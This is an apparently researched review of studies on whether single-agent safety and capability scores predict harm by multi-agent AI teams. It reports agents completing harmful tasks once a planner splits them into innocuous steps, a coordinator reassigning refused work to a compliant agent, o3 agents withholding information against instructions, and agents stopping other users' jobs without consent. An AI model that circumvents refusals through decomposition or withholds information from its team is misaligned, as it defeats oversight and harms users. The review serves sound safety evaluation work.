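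Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone. It caused harm in about 90.7% when it filled both roles in CoAct-1, a framework in which one agent divides the task into steps and another carries them out. The second figure is calculated from the results for the two types of danger. Part of the gap of about 18 percentage points may come from the team's higher step limit, which was 25, compared with 15 for the lone agent. A team with GPT-5 as the planner and Sonnet in the other role caused harm in 92.7% of tasks, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork because the team included a second model.

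A further experiment suggests that teams are more likely to cause harm because the task is divided. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but that a team with Sonnet as its operator had carried out. The lone Sonnet agent caused harm in 27.9% of these tasks when given the original instruction and 79.1% when given the planner's full list of steps. The effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller, because the experiment used only tasks where the lone agent and the team had behaved differently. But the effect appeared without a second agent, so the way a planner words its instructions can be enough to make a model carry out a harmful task it would otherwise refuse.

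The planner also refused more often when it could delegate in larger steps. Of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it had to divide the work into very small steps and 15 when it could hand over the whole task at once. A whole task such as "Log in to the bank and transfer the money" sounds riskier than a small step such as "type the username".

In one case, a safer agent seems to have made the team less safe. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, caused harm in about 95% of tasks alone. With Sonnet as planner and UI-TARS as operator, the team caused harm in about 83%. Replacing UI-TARS with Sonnet, which caused harm much less often alone, raised the team's rate to about 91%. UI-TARS may have been less able to finish some harmful tasks when it worked from a planner's steps.

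### Ranking six models

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) publish enough figures in *Delegated Misalignment* to test whether solo scores rank teams correctly. They gave six models 49 plainly harmful requests. Each model first answered alone, then worked as a pair. In the pair, a principal received the request and could delegate to a subordinate that saw only the principal's instruction.

| Model | Lone agent complied fully (%) | Subordinate carried out its instruction fully (%) | Principal passed on harmful intent (%) |
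|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5 | 28.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3 | 63.3 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6 | 77.6 | 65.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 16.3 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.23. Qwen complied least often alone, but its pair had the second-highest rate of full execution. Using each solo rate as the forecast for the pair gives an R² of −0.36. If the solo score is instead the share of requests the model refused outright, the rank correlation rises to 0.54. With six models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, since random orderings produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.45.

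The comparison has two weaknesses. The principal's prompt included pressure to finish the task, such as a deadline, while the lone agent's didn't, so the pairs may have complied more because of the pressure. The middle column also counts every instruction a subordinate carried out, even if the principal had removed the harmful part. GPT-5 relayed harmful intent in 2.0% of tasks, so most of its 36.7% came from instructions the judge had marked as cleaned up.

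Ying and colleagues argue that the instructions were often not fully cleaned up. This is supported by a version of the experiment where subordinates had tools, in which GPT-5 pairs made malicious tool calls in 34.7% of tasks. But if the cleaned-up instructions in the first version were harmless, only the Qwen and DeepSeek pairs could have been more harmful than the lone agent. The Claude pair was safer than the lone agent whether or not those instructions were harmless.

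### Whether conflicting goals exaggerate the gap

One objection to the two Anthropic-affiliated studies is that their tasks force a choice between safety and another goal. The consulting requests invite unethical answers, and no program can meet both targets in the sepsis or news task. A team that pursues its business goal more effectively will therefore almost automatically score lower on ethics. The results for Opus 4.5 fit this explanation, because the business advantage and the ethics gap shrank together in consulting and sepsis.

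The objection is right that the results don't show how often gaps occur. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic scenarios with a gap exist, and an average over 12 tasks chosen to reveal one doesn't predict what an operator will see in routine work. The objection is weaker as an explanation of why gaps occur, because adding a safety lead and a document closed most of the gap while the two goals still conflicted. OS-BLIND also found a gap with harmless instructions and no business target, but every OS-BLIND task contains a danger, so it doesn't represent routine work either.

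Teams can also be safer than lone agents. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested whether medical AI models give less harmful advice when other models review or combine their answers. Only some teams did better than a single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work. Review may have helped more here than in the software teams because the medical reviewers saw the whole answer, while most of the software reviewers checked only one part of a program.

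The insurer's work lies between these cases. Most claims are routine, but rejecting a valid claim saves money, so an instruction to keep costs down would create the kind of conflict that Shen and colleagues studied. The insurer could run the same practice claims through a lone agent and the team, with and without that instruction, to find out how much of the gap between the two the conflict causes.

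## The same agents in different arrangements

Comparing a lone agent with a team shows how teamwork affects safety, but an operator often has to choose between teams. Researchers can study that choice by keeping the agents the same and changing how they work together. Because the solo scores also stay the same, they can't account for any change in the harm rate.

Experimenters rarely keep the agents completely fixed. Giving an agent a new role changes its prompt and often its tools, and an operator could test the agent alone in that new role. Changing only the agents' speaking order is a cleaner experiment, because every prompt, tool and model stays the same.

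### Roles, links and memory

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) adapted three benchmarks in which a user asks an agent to do something harmful. BrowserART has 100 requests for an agent that operates a web browser, RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for harmful code, and the version of OS-Harm they used has 44 tasks on a desktop computer. They gave the same requests to a single agent and to 12 teams, changing the roles, links or memory but not the grading rules.

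An LLM judge sorted the runs into four outcomes: refusal during planning, refusal by an agent assigned to carry out the work, a harmful action that did not achieve the user's goal, and a completed harmful task. The harm rates below count only completed tasks and come from GPT-4o, the study's main model.

| Arrangement | Browser (%) | Code (%) | Desktop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
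| Coordinator, one executor, rough plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Coordinator, one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator, one executor, one action at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| The same, with shared memory | 33.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
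| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists in direct contact | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |
| The same, with shared memory | 8.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

Roles had the largest effect on the browser tasks, where the harm rate ranged from 3% to 38%. Links had the largest effect on the code tasks, where the rate ranged from 17.5% to 42.5%. On the desktop tasks, roles and links each moved the rate by 6.8 points, which is only three of the 44 tasks. Memory, meaning what the agents could see, had the smallest effect and never moved GPT-4o's harm rate by more than 6.3 points when roles and links were fixed.

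No arrangement was safest on all three benchmarks. Among the teams of four specialists with private memory, the one with a coordinator was the most harmful on browser tasks and the least harmful on the other two benchmarks. An insurer that copied the safest design from a browser experiment could therefore end up with a poor design for its own work.

Counting partly completed harm makes the differences larger. On browser tasks, the lone agent took at least one harmful action in 24% of runs, compared with 58% for the team with two specialists. On code tasks, the lone agent did so in 13% of runs and the chain in 66%.

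Ordinary performance tests wouldn't have revealed that the teams with a coordinator and specialists completed harmful tasks about three to four times as often as the lone agent did. On harmless browser tasks, the lone agent succeeded 93% of the time and these teams succeeded 95% to 98% of the time.

Teams were usually more harmful than a lone agent. The models and benchmarks that Hagag and colleagues tested give 132 comparisons between a team and a lone agent running the same model. The team had a higher harm rate in 82, the same rate in 29 and a lower rate in 21. Many of these differences are small, and the labels contain some errors. The researchers checked a tenth of the logs they hadn't already reviewed and found discrepancies in 7% of that sample.

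### What a specialist can't see

Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists do harmful work because a fragment of a request hides the purpose of the whole, as in the computer tasks that Ding and colleagues studied. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) tested five team designs on four benchmarks and found the same problem with coordinators that delegate very small steps.

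Arora and colleagues also traced where each team's safeguards failed. In one run, the coordinator noticed the danger but went ahead, and the agent below it lacked the context to object. In another, the coordinator missed the danger. An agent below it refused, but the coordinator gave the work to a second agent, which complied. Both runs ended in harm, so a developer couldn't work out from the harm rate alone which part of the team to fix.

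But missing context can't explain all of the increase on browser tasks. The coordinator works from the user's request whichever team it leads. As coordinator, GPT-4o still refused during planning in 82% to 94% of runs with one executor and in only 40% to 45% with specialists. Dividing the task into small steps doesn't explain the increase either, since the team that delegated one action at a time had the lowest harm rate. The coordinator's instructions, which tell it how to divide the work, may have made it less likely to refuse.

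The coordinator makes its plan before the other agents act, so an operator could have tested it alone, with the prompt it would use in the team, and probably noticed the drop in refusals. GPT-4o's score as a general-purpose agent would not have shown this drop.

### The order of four loan reviewers

Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents fixed more strictly. Four agents running the same model assessed loan applications in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the decision. The 5,760 invented applications covered every combination of the chosen names, credit scores, visa types, incomes, ages and loan sizes. The researchers gave the same applications to every order of agents.

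| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate (%) | Highest approval rate (%) | Range (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4 | 95.4 | 59.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 21.5 | 8.4 |

The range of about 28 points given earlier for the small Llama model comes from the body of the paper, and the 59-point range comes from the complete results in its appendix.

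Bajaj and colleagues report only approval rates for the different orders, and approval rates don't measure harm. Approving 95% of applicants might mean lending to people who can't repay, and approving 36% might mean turning away people who can. The risk label they gave each application would let them count these mistakes.

Putting the risk manager first led to the lowest approval rates, and putting the data scientist first led to the highest. Bajaj and colleagues argue that the first agent frames the case for the others. Changing the order also changes who makes the final decision, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of speaking first from that of deciding last.

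For the largest models, other results in the paper suggest that the first agent matters most. The agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The team's decision was therefore almost always the one the first agent made before reading any messages. If so, an analyst could predict the approval rate for all 24 orders from four solo tests, one for each role. A forecast based on one score per model would miss the effect of speaking order, but an analyst could account for it by using a separate score for each role and noting which role speaks first.

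Bajaj and colleagues also write that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each agent works alone. They don't publish those rates, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the near-total agreement in teams running the 70B model.

### Whether the model still matters

The paper's title makes the much broader claim that safety and fairness depend on interaction topology and "Not on Model Scale or Alignment". Its experiments don't test the part about alignment, because every agent kept the same role prompt and whatever safety training its model already had. The results show that order can matter when alignment is held constant, but alignment could matter just as much.

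Bajaj and colleagues argue that sensitivity to order persists or grows in larger models, but in their own data the range fell by 63% and the standard deviation by 68% between the 3B and 70B Llama models. These models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

The model also mattered when the agents voted independently and a judge combined their votes. The 3B team approved about 98% of all applications and 95% of those with low credit scores. The 70B team still distinguished between risks, approving about 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

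Bajaj and colleagues have better evidence that larger models correct one another less. The 3B agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models of 70B or more corrected less than 0.1%. But this is also a difference between models, so it doesn't support the claim that only the links matter.

Hagag and colleagues' results for other models contradict the claim more directly. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4's harm rate was at most 3% in each of the 12 teams, while Llama 70B's was at least 26%. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Hagag and colleagues write that the model matters at least as much as the architecture.

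### Comparing the two sources of variation

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 300 adversarial cases for teams of agents, set in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The attacks target the user's request, the material agents read or the agents themselves. *TAMAS* tested ten models in three arrangements built with AutoGen, a software framework for teams: one with a coordinator, one with a fixed rotation, and one in which each agent chooses who acts next. It also tested seven of the models in two arrangements built with CrewAI, another framework. It gave each combination of model and arrangement a safety score, where higher is safer.

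The published tables are complete enough to split the variance as in the earlier example with two models and two arrangements. The first column of percentages gives the highest possible R² for any predictor based only on which model a team runs. The last column combines interaction effects with chance variation.

| Outcome | Models × arrangements | Model (%) | Arrangement (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
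| Harm rate on browser tasks (Hagag and colleagues) | 6 × 12 | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| Harm rate on desktop tasks (Hagag and colleagues) | 3 × 12 | 12 | 33 | 55 |
| Safety score, AutoGen only (Kavathekar and colleagues) | 10 × 3 | 67 | 6 | 27 |
| Safety score, AutoGen and CrewAI (Kavathekar and colleagues) | 7 × 5 | 28 | 17 | 55 |
| The same, without Llama-3.1-8B | 6 × 5 | 54 | 25 | 21 |

The model explains most of the variance on the browser tasks and in the AutoGen teams. It does not explain most of the variance on the desktop tasks, but that result is unreliable. With 44 tasks, a harm rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the spread of the 36 rates.

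Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the change when CrewAI is included. It scored between 14 and 32 in the AutoGen teams but 77 and 91 in the two CrewAI teams, where it refused far more often. Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that CrewAI teams are safer than AutoGen teams. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the two coordinated arrangements score almost the same on average, at 30.5 for CrewAI and 30.9 for AutoGen, though CrewAI's sequential team still leads AutoGen's fixed rotation by about 5 points.

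A high safety score can also come from a team that gets little done. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 54, the highest of any model in an AutoGen team, but that team completed only 17% of harmless tasks.

Averaging over types of attack also hides some effects of arrangement. The average safety scores of the three AutoGen arrangements differ by less than 6 points, but attacks through material that agents read succeeded in 27% of cases with a coordinator and 56% with a fixed rotation. Those figures matter more than the average to an insurer whose agents read documents from strangers.

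The result of the loan experiment is the opposite of the result on the browser tasks. The two Llama models' approval rates average 81% and 83% over all 24 orders, so the choice between them explains less than 1% of the variance. The two models still behave differently, since the small model's results are far more spread out.

### Safety instructions in sixteen languages

Bajaj and colleagues did not test alignment, but Fukui (2026) varied a form of it in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. The study put ten agents in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure becomes more coercive over 15 turns. Fukui varied how many agents, from none to all ten, received an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep to their ethics under pressure. This changes the agents and keeps the arrangement fixed, so it tests whether a safety measure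 has the same effect on a group in different settings.

Fukui measured the outcome by counting words and text markers in the conversation. With each share standardised, the main index is

collective pathology = private monologue + sexual content − protective language.

With more instructed agents, the index fell by 1.84 standard deviations (Hedges' g) in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese (p = 0.038). Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire".

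In a larger study of 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, the instruction had the expected benefit in eight languages. In the other eight, the index rose or the instruction showed no effect, so fewer than eight may be true reversals. Fukui links the pattern to how far a culture accepts hierarchy, but the correlation of 0.47 across the 16 languages could be due to chance (p = 0.064). A further study found the English benefit in all three model families tested, while the Japanese reversal depended on the model.

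The index is a weak measure of harm because it counts private monologue as a sign of pathology, and an agent that thinks privately may not hurt anybody. Fukui's second index, for dissociation, adds protective language and subtracts sexual content, and it rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But an instruction that worked perfectly would also raise this index, because it would increase protective language and reduce sexual content. The two indices add up to twice the monologue score, so both can rise only if the agents write more private monologue.

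The paper is also inconsistent about the language of the instruction, which one passage says was English in every condition and another says was translated for each language. If Japanese conversations began with an English instruction, the mismatch might have contributed to the reversal.

Fukui compared agents running the same safety-trained models with and without a safety instruction in the prompt, so the results don't show that safety training itself backfires. Training changes a model's weights, and its effects may carry over between languages differently from a prompt's. The finding still matters to operators, who usually control prompts but not training. For example, an insurer that tested a safety instruction only in English could be wrong about whether it helps its Japanese-speaking agents.

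### Agents that serve different users

The teams discussed so far all worked for one user or organisation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person but share a limited resource. It compares these teams with a single coordinator agent that serves everybody, in 77 scenarios with up to five recent models. The main outcome is how well the group's needs are met, which is closer to task performance than to harm.

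In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Direct messaging didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent appointments into a full calendar and rebook any patients they displaced. In the episodes that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81.0% of patients without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Teams without direct messages could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

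The clinic also shows that teamwork can lower success rates more for some models than for others. When patients' information arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator, with a success rate of 92.6%, but its teams reached only 56.9%. Opus 5 was a worse coordinator, at 84.6%, but its teams did better, at 70.2%.

Clearer instructions removed the deficit for both Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions. The original deficit was therefore avoidable even with separate agents.

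The closest measure of harm is how often agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never. Groups usually had better results in episodes with this interference than in other episodes of the same scenario. An operator who chose a team by its group score could therefore end up with one that interferes with other users' jobs.

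### Why estimates of structure differ

Shen and colleagues found only weak effects of structure in a regression on 90 simulated consultancies, while in other experiments changing the arrangement multiplied harm rates several times. The choice of model explains part of this disagreement. Across the same 12 teams and browser tasks, harm rates varied by 3 points for GPT-5.4, 5 for GPT-5-mini, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 19 for Llama 70B, 30 for Qwen3-VL and 35 for GPT-4o. The three models with the smallest ranges almost never did harm when run alone, while the two with the largest did harm in about 10% of solo runs. Testing only the safest models would therefore make the effect of structure look small.

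A structure that is safer than others on one task can be more dangerous on another. For GPT-4o, the gap between the best and worst ways of linking four specialists was 24 points on browser tasks and 25 on code tasks, but only 11 points when each arrangement's results were averaged over all three benchmarks. Averaging across tasks can therefore make structure look unimportant even when it strongly affects safety on each task.

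Neither explanation fits the consultancies well, because their tasks were all of one kind and their model's ethics scores fell sharply in teams. The narrow range of structures is a more likely reason. This fits the results of Hagag and colleagues, who found that changing what GPT-4o's agents could remember had little effect on harm, while changing which agent planned the work and which tools the others held had a much larger effect.

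## Do better-scoring models make safer teams?

The loan and browser experiments kept the agents fixed and changed the arrangement. Other researchers keep the arrangement fixed and change the model, which shows whether models with better scores also make safer teams. An insurer that has already settled on a chain of four agents needs this comparison to choose the model.

### No direct test

The most direct evidence would come from a study that tested the safety of many agents individually, built teams from them, and regressed the teams' harm rates on the agents' individual scores. A limited search of research papers found no such study.

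Srinivasan and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They conclude that an operator can't forecast how a team will behave from evaluations of single agents that use the same model, but their regressions use the model's identity as a predictor, not its solo score. Ying and colleagues report figures from which one could calculate a rank correlation between solo and paired compliance, but for only six models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports correlations across up to 13 models and several ways of adapting them. Team success correlated positively with how much information agents passed on (r = 0.91) and negatively with their unsafe choices (r = −0.64). Both measures come from the team's own runs, so neither was available before the team ran.

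If the true correlation between solo safety and team harm were 0.5, a direct test would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 300 runs per team, that means 9,000 team runs in a single arrangement, plus the solo tests.

Most of the available studies use a model's general capability in place of its safety score, and most measure performance instead of harm.

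### Thirteen models recommend songs

The strongest correlation comes from Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They asked whether agents that can see earlier agents' choices still choose as they would alone.

The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents did this without seeing other agents' choices. Eight groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had (weak influence). Another eight groups saw these counts with the songs listed in order of popularity (strong influence). The agents never exchanged messages, so these groups were closer to a crowd than to the insurer's team.

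The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a group's choices with the same model's independent choices. If pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the group and qᵢ is its share among independent agents,

divergence = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

If there are only two songs and independent agents like them equally, a group that splits 60–40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that splits 90–10 has a divergence of 0.37. A divergence of zero means that seeing other agents' choices did not change the totals.

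Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general capability score, tended to diverge less. Across 13 models, the rank correlation was −0.851 under strong influence (95% interval roughly −0.96 to −0.55) and −0.551 under weak influence (95% interval roughly −0.85 to just above zero).

Part of this correlation comes from a difference between two types of model. Five of the 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and they diverged much less than the others. If all five had ranked above the other eight on the index and below them on divergence, the expected rank correlation would be −0.71 even if the index predicted nothing within either type. The actual results were close to this, since under strong influence four of the five reasoning models diverged less than all eight non-reasoning models. The index may therefore be much less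 useful for choosing between two reasoning models than one would expect from the correlation of −0.851.

Squaring the rank correlation of −0.851 gives 0.72, which is the share of variance in the models' divergence ranks that their index ranks explain. It is not the share of variance in divergence itself, because ranks leave out how far apart the models are. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on an index and have divergences of 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rank correlation is −1, so its square is 1, but the best straight line explains only 53% of the variance in divergence because it can't fit both the first model and the other four. The real divergences were also uneven. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the level of people in a similar experiment with music downloads, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

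The index also can't predict how one particular group will turn out. Hashemi and colleagues found that the eight groups running the same model under the same conditions often favoured different songs. For all 13 models, when influence was strong, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

This experiment does not measure harm, since nobody is hurt when a crowd converges on one song. The independent choices are not a standard of correctness either, because a model with poor judgement that ignores the crowd would have a very low divergence. The result matters for safety mainly where agents are supposed to check one another. If the insurer's checking agent tends to agree with whatever the reading agent concluded, it will miss errors that it would have caught alone. This experiment suggests that more capable models may be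 less prone to that.

### Eight models fight wildfires

*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) varied both the model and how the agents were organized. Teams of up to 50 agents controlled simulated firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters in 25 wildfire missions. The researchers ran eight models under their own method, which builds a hierarchy of managers to suit each mission, and under four earlier methods.

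They tested the effects with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the variation associated with a factor to the remaining variation, and averages about 1 if the factor has no effect. The model had a statistically significant effect on the final mission score (F = 13.89), but the interaction between model and method had no statistically significant effect (F = 0.90, p = 0.62).

If there really were no interaction, the insurer could compare models in one arrangement and expect the same differences in another. But the test pools every combination of model and method, so it could miss one model that works badly with one method. It also covers only performance, and in the harm data from Hagag and colleagues and from Kavathekar and colleagues, interaction and chance together accounted for between 11% and 55% of the variance.

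The choice of model had a significant effect, but better-scoring models didn't always make better teams. Gemma-4-it and Qwen-3.6 had the best overall results under the new method, ahead of larger models such as ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro that do very well on coding and maths benchmarks. An operator who relied on those benchmarks to choose a model would have ended up with a worse-performing team.

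The mission's effect was roughly seven times as large as the model's. F is an average per degree of freedom, so multiplying it by the number of models or missions minus one gives the relative size of each effect, about 97 for the model (13.89 × 7) and 699 for the mission (29.11 × 24). The ratio is approximate because the degrees of freedom printed in the paper don't match its eight models.

The method also made a large difference. Across the same eight models, teams succeeded in 53.1% of runs with a hierarchy designed by a human expert, compared with 6.9% to 13.5% with the four earlier methods.

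### Agents that withhold information

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, general capability barely predicted how well a group performed. Ten agents running the same model had 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents held most of those pieces at the start, and a public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

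A simple program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks. The figures given earlier, 17% for o3 and 50% for the weaker o3-mini, are shares of that total. Across eight models, the correlation between group output and Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on users' votes on pairs of answers, was 0.16 (R² = 0.025). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so a strong relationship is still possible. However, ranking models by their individual scores can badly mispredict how their groups rank, as it does for o3 and o3-mini.

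A group can fail because its agents won't share information or because they can't organise their work. The researchers separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information for the agents, so they only had to answer requests and submit finished tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the simple program's 204 tasks.

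| Model | Normal (%) | Requests automated (%) | Answers automated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When software answered the requests, o3's output reached 94.9%, so it could do the work. Output fell to 15.2% when its agents had to answer requests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but did poorly at requesting it and at submitting tasks.

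The agents' private notes support this explanation for o3. The researchers found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. When agents received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about 49% of the simple program's.

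The case against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play, its agents answered 94.6% of requests and the group reached 50.4%. With requests automated, the group reached only 17.2%, even though the agents had less to do. Reluctance to share can't easily explain this drop in output, unless the automatic requests changed how the agents behaved. For example, the agents may have found large numbers of automatic requests harder to handle than their own more selective ones.

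The lower of a model's two automated test results predicts normal output much better than its Arena rating does, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.08. This makes sense because a group can't make up for weakness in one skill with strength in the other. But the forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only eight models, nobody specified it before seeing the results, and the tests took place in the same game with ten agents. The result still suggests that an insurer should test the specific things its agents must do for each other, such as passing on a warning when asked.

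Withholding information against explicit instructions only lowers output in this game, but it could cause harm elsewhere. For example, if the reading agent didn't pass on a note that a claim was suspicious, the paying agent might release the money.

### Good alone, poor in pairs

An agent can also share everything it knows and still fail because its partner misunderstands it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models and six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, either with a complete map or with two partial maps that together showed everything. Then two copies of the model each received one partial map and had to agree on every move.

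The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents covered. A pair that starts eight steps from the goal and ends two steps away scores 0.75. Half the models solved almost every maze when given a complete map, but nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. Pairs of o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, although both models could solve the mazes alone.

So many models scored close to the maximum on the solo test that it could not predict these differences. Harder mazes might separate the models better. Larger models and reasoning models tended to do better in pairs, as in the song experiment, but there were exceptions such as Grok-3, which did worse than the smaller Grok-3-mini.

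Misunderstandings often began with the first message. In one pair, an agent gave locations as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. Neither noticed at first, because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. In the example Davidson and colleagues publish, o3 opened by defining its coordinates and listing what it could see, while GPT-4.1-mini suggested describing the area around the start but didn't say how. Two GPT-4.1-mini agents did substantially better on the maze when o3 wrote the opening message and they continued from there.

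An operator could inspect that opening message without running a team, because the agent writes it before receiving a reply. But the operator wouldn't learn from it how the agent behaves when it goes second. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its vaguer style. The pair scored 0.62, compared with 0.77 when o3 opened.

Scores for pairs of copies don't reliably predict how a mixed pair will score either. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 0.48 and two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 0.76, an average of 0.62. A mixed pair scored 0.68 when Claude opened and 0.86 when Gemini opened, and the 0.86 is better than either model's score with its own copy.

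Results for o3 also differed between the two cooperation studies. It was one of the best partners in the mazes but one of the worst at sharing information. This may be because neither agent could finish a maze without sharing, while an agent in the information game gained nothing for itself by helping. "Good at teamwork" may therefore be too broad a description to predict how a model will do in a new team.

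### The same dispute about people

Psychologists disagree in a similar way about human groups. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a general ability that carries over from one task to another and depends only weakly on members' intelligence. They found stronger links with members' social sensitivity and with how evenly members took turns speaking. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017, arguing that members' intelligence accounts for most of the differences between groups.

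The debate about human groups can't settle the question for language models, but it has produced useful tests. In a "hidden profile" task, each member knows different facts, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark of 65 such tasks, starting from five used in experiments with people. The benchmark is designed to detect coordination failures rather than weak individual reasoning, whereas a general capability score mixes the two.

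### Whether safety scores predict other safety scores

All these studies use capability or cooperation scores. An insurer would more naturally start with a safety benchmark, but a safety score is unlikely to reliably predict harm caused by a team if it can't predict how safely the same model behaves in another solo test.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can correctly label records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in what its tools return. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, so most comparisons leave it out.

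AgentHarm and InjecAgent ranked the same 18 models very differently. The rank correlation between their published scores was about −0.24. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst InjecAgent score. An insurer whose agents read documents from strangers could therefore choose a poor model if it relied on AgentHarm alone.

Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three other solo tests. One measured success at customer-service tasks. Another measured how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The last measured how well it resisted jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. To keep general knowledge from influencing the results, they first removed the part of each ranking that could be predicted from two knowledge exams, then correlated what was left.

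| Solo safety score | Task success | Avoids blackmail and leaks | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

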